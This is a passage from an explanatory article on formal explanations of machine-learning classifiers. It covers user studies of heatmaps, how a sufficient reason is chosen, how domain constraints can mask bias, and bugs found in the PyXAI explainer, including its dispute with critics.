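| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Correctness clearly helped, since people with the two worst heatmaps did little better than chance. The study was inconclusive about whether people benefit from an increase in correctness from 85% to 100%. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, and nearly three-quarters couldn't describe the rule.

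Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This counts in favour of rigour, because it suggests that people can't tell when an explanation is misleading them.

A heatmap is a poor substitute for a sufficient reason, though, because it highlights features without showing which of their values matter. An explanation such as "failed exam and poor grades" gives both the features and their values. The students who predicted so well with Anchors had explanations in this form. Whether people would do as well with a nine-feature sufficient reason is an open question.

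A proof might also make people trust a model too much. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's decisions, whether or not the decisions were right. The three white pixels that guarantee the answer "zero" correctly explain the network's decision, but nobody should trust that network with such images.

### Which reason, and who chooses?

The order in which the deletion algorithm tests the features can greatly affect the size of the sufficient reason it returns. Suppose a model with 50 features outputs yes if the first feature is present or if all the other 49 are. If someone has all 50, the first feature alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the other 49 together. The deletion algorithm returns the 49 if it tests the first feature first.

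Choosing the shortest reason avoids this. Wang and colleagues instead break ties in favour of the most likely set of feature values. In the admissions example, under the naive Bayes model, about 29% of applicants have both work experience and good grades, but only about 8% have the features in either of the two longer reasons. "Work experience and good grades" is therefore both the shortest and the most likely reason for admitting + + + +.

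A third criterion is generality. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) shows how to find the most general explanation when explanations can use a range of values for a feature instead of its exact value, and reports that this is feasible in practice.

Responding to criticism of PyXAI, an explanation library for tree-based models, its developers use an example to show why generality matters. A model recommends a medication for a 25-year-old, and the person's age alone guarantees the recommendation. The explanation "aged 25" would look harmless to a doctor. The more general explanation, "older than 5 and no older than 30", shows that the model would also recommend the medication for a six-year-old. A doctor who knows that children must not take it would then see the mistake.

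Domain constraints give whoever issues an explanation more room to pick a convenient one. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, Bob's plain sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown", so both contain a protected feature. Suppose Bob also plays for the men's football team, which the classifier ignores. With the constraint that everyone on this team is male, "good grades and on the men's team" becomes a sufficient reason. It contains no protected feature, so the test for bias no longer detects the problem.

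Lowering the required precision also makes an explanation harder to challenge. If the university promised only 95% precision, it could dismiss any counterexample as one of the expected exceptions.

Some safeguards don't depend on the issuer's goodwill. The set of necessary features and the complete reason are the same whichever sufficient reason the issuer chooses. A regulator could also set the criterion for choosing a reason in advance and require the issuer to publish its constraints, threshold and distribution. But the regulator would still need access to the model to check the proof.

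### Bugs in the explainer

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. *PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, describes a library that uses the model itself to generate explanations, "ensuring them to be faithful". In November 2025, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, by Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, challenged this claim. It checked PyXAI's output against the standard definitions and separately counted explanations that were not sufficient and those that were sufficient but not minimal.

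In their response, the developers of PyXAI acknowledge one bug. In random forests with two classes, PyXAI did not apply the tie-breaking rule correctly when equal numbers of trees voted for each class. If a forest of four trees splits two against two and the tie-breaking rule is to reject, an explainer that treats the tie as an admission may give a faulty proof that an insufficient set is sufficient. The developers fixed the bug and say that such cases do not look frequent in the critics' results.

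PyXAI's developers attribute the much more numerous failures of minimality to a difference in definitions, and they have a good case. In the full medication example, the model outputs yes for anyone older than 5 who is either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, PyXAI gives two explanations: "older than 5 and no older than 30" and "older than 5 and unvaccinated". Under the critics' definition, which uses the person's exact values, "aged 25" is sufficient and vaccination status is superfluous. The second explanation therefore counts as an error, although it is true and also covers people whom "aged 25" does not.

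PyXAI's developers reply that two of the false contrastive explanations disappear when the program takes a domain theory into account, "as it should be". PyXAI represents "older than 5" and "older than 30" as separate yes/no variables, so it needs the theory to exclude people who are older than 30 but not older than 5. But a user who doesn't know this can get a false explanation, even though the developers promise faithful ones.

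A later problem arose when XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, changed how it stores the starting value that it adds to the trees' outputs. PyXAI's *Release Notes* for version 2.0.0 report that this change caused PyXAI to give incorrect predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3, and that the new release fixes them. Even a small error in the starting value can reverse a close decision, and any proof then describes the wrong model, as with the careless compilation of the admissions classifier.

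Marques-Silva writes that the formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers for bugs, and mentions some work on certifying them. Certifying an explainer means proving it correct or having it produce evidence that a simpler program can check. If an explainer reports an exception, it is easy to check by running the original model on that input. If it reports that no exception exists, many SAT solvers can write out their proof for an independent checker.

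Such a check wouldn't have caught the tie-breaking or XGBoost bugs, because a solver can reason correctly about an incorrect copy of the model. To find errors in the copy, developers can compare its decisions with the original model's on many inputs. This would probably have exposed the wrong starting value quickly, but a random sample could easily miss a rare tie.
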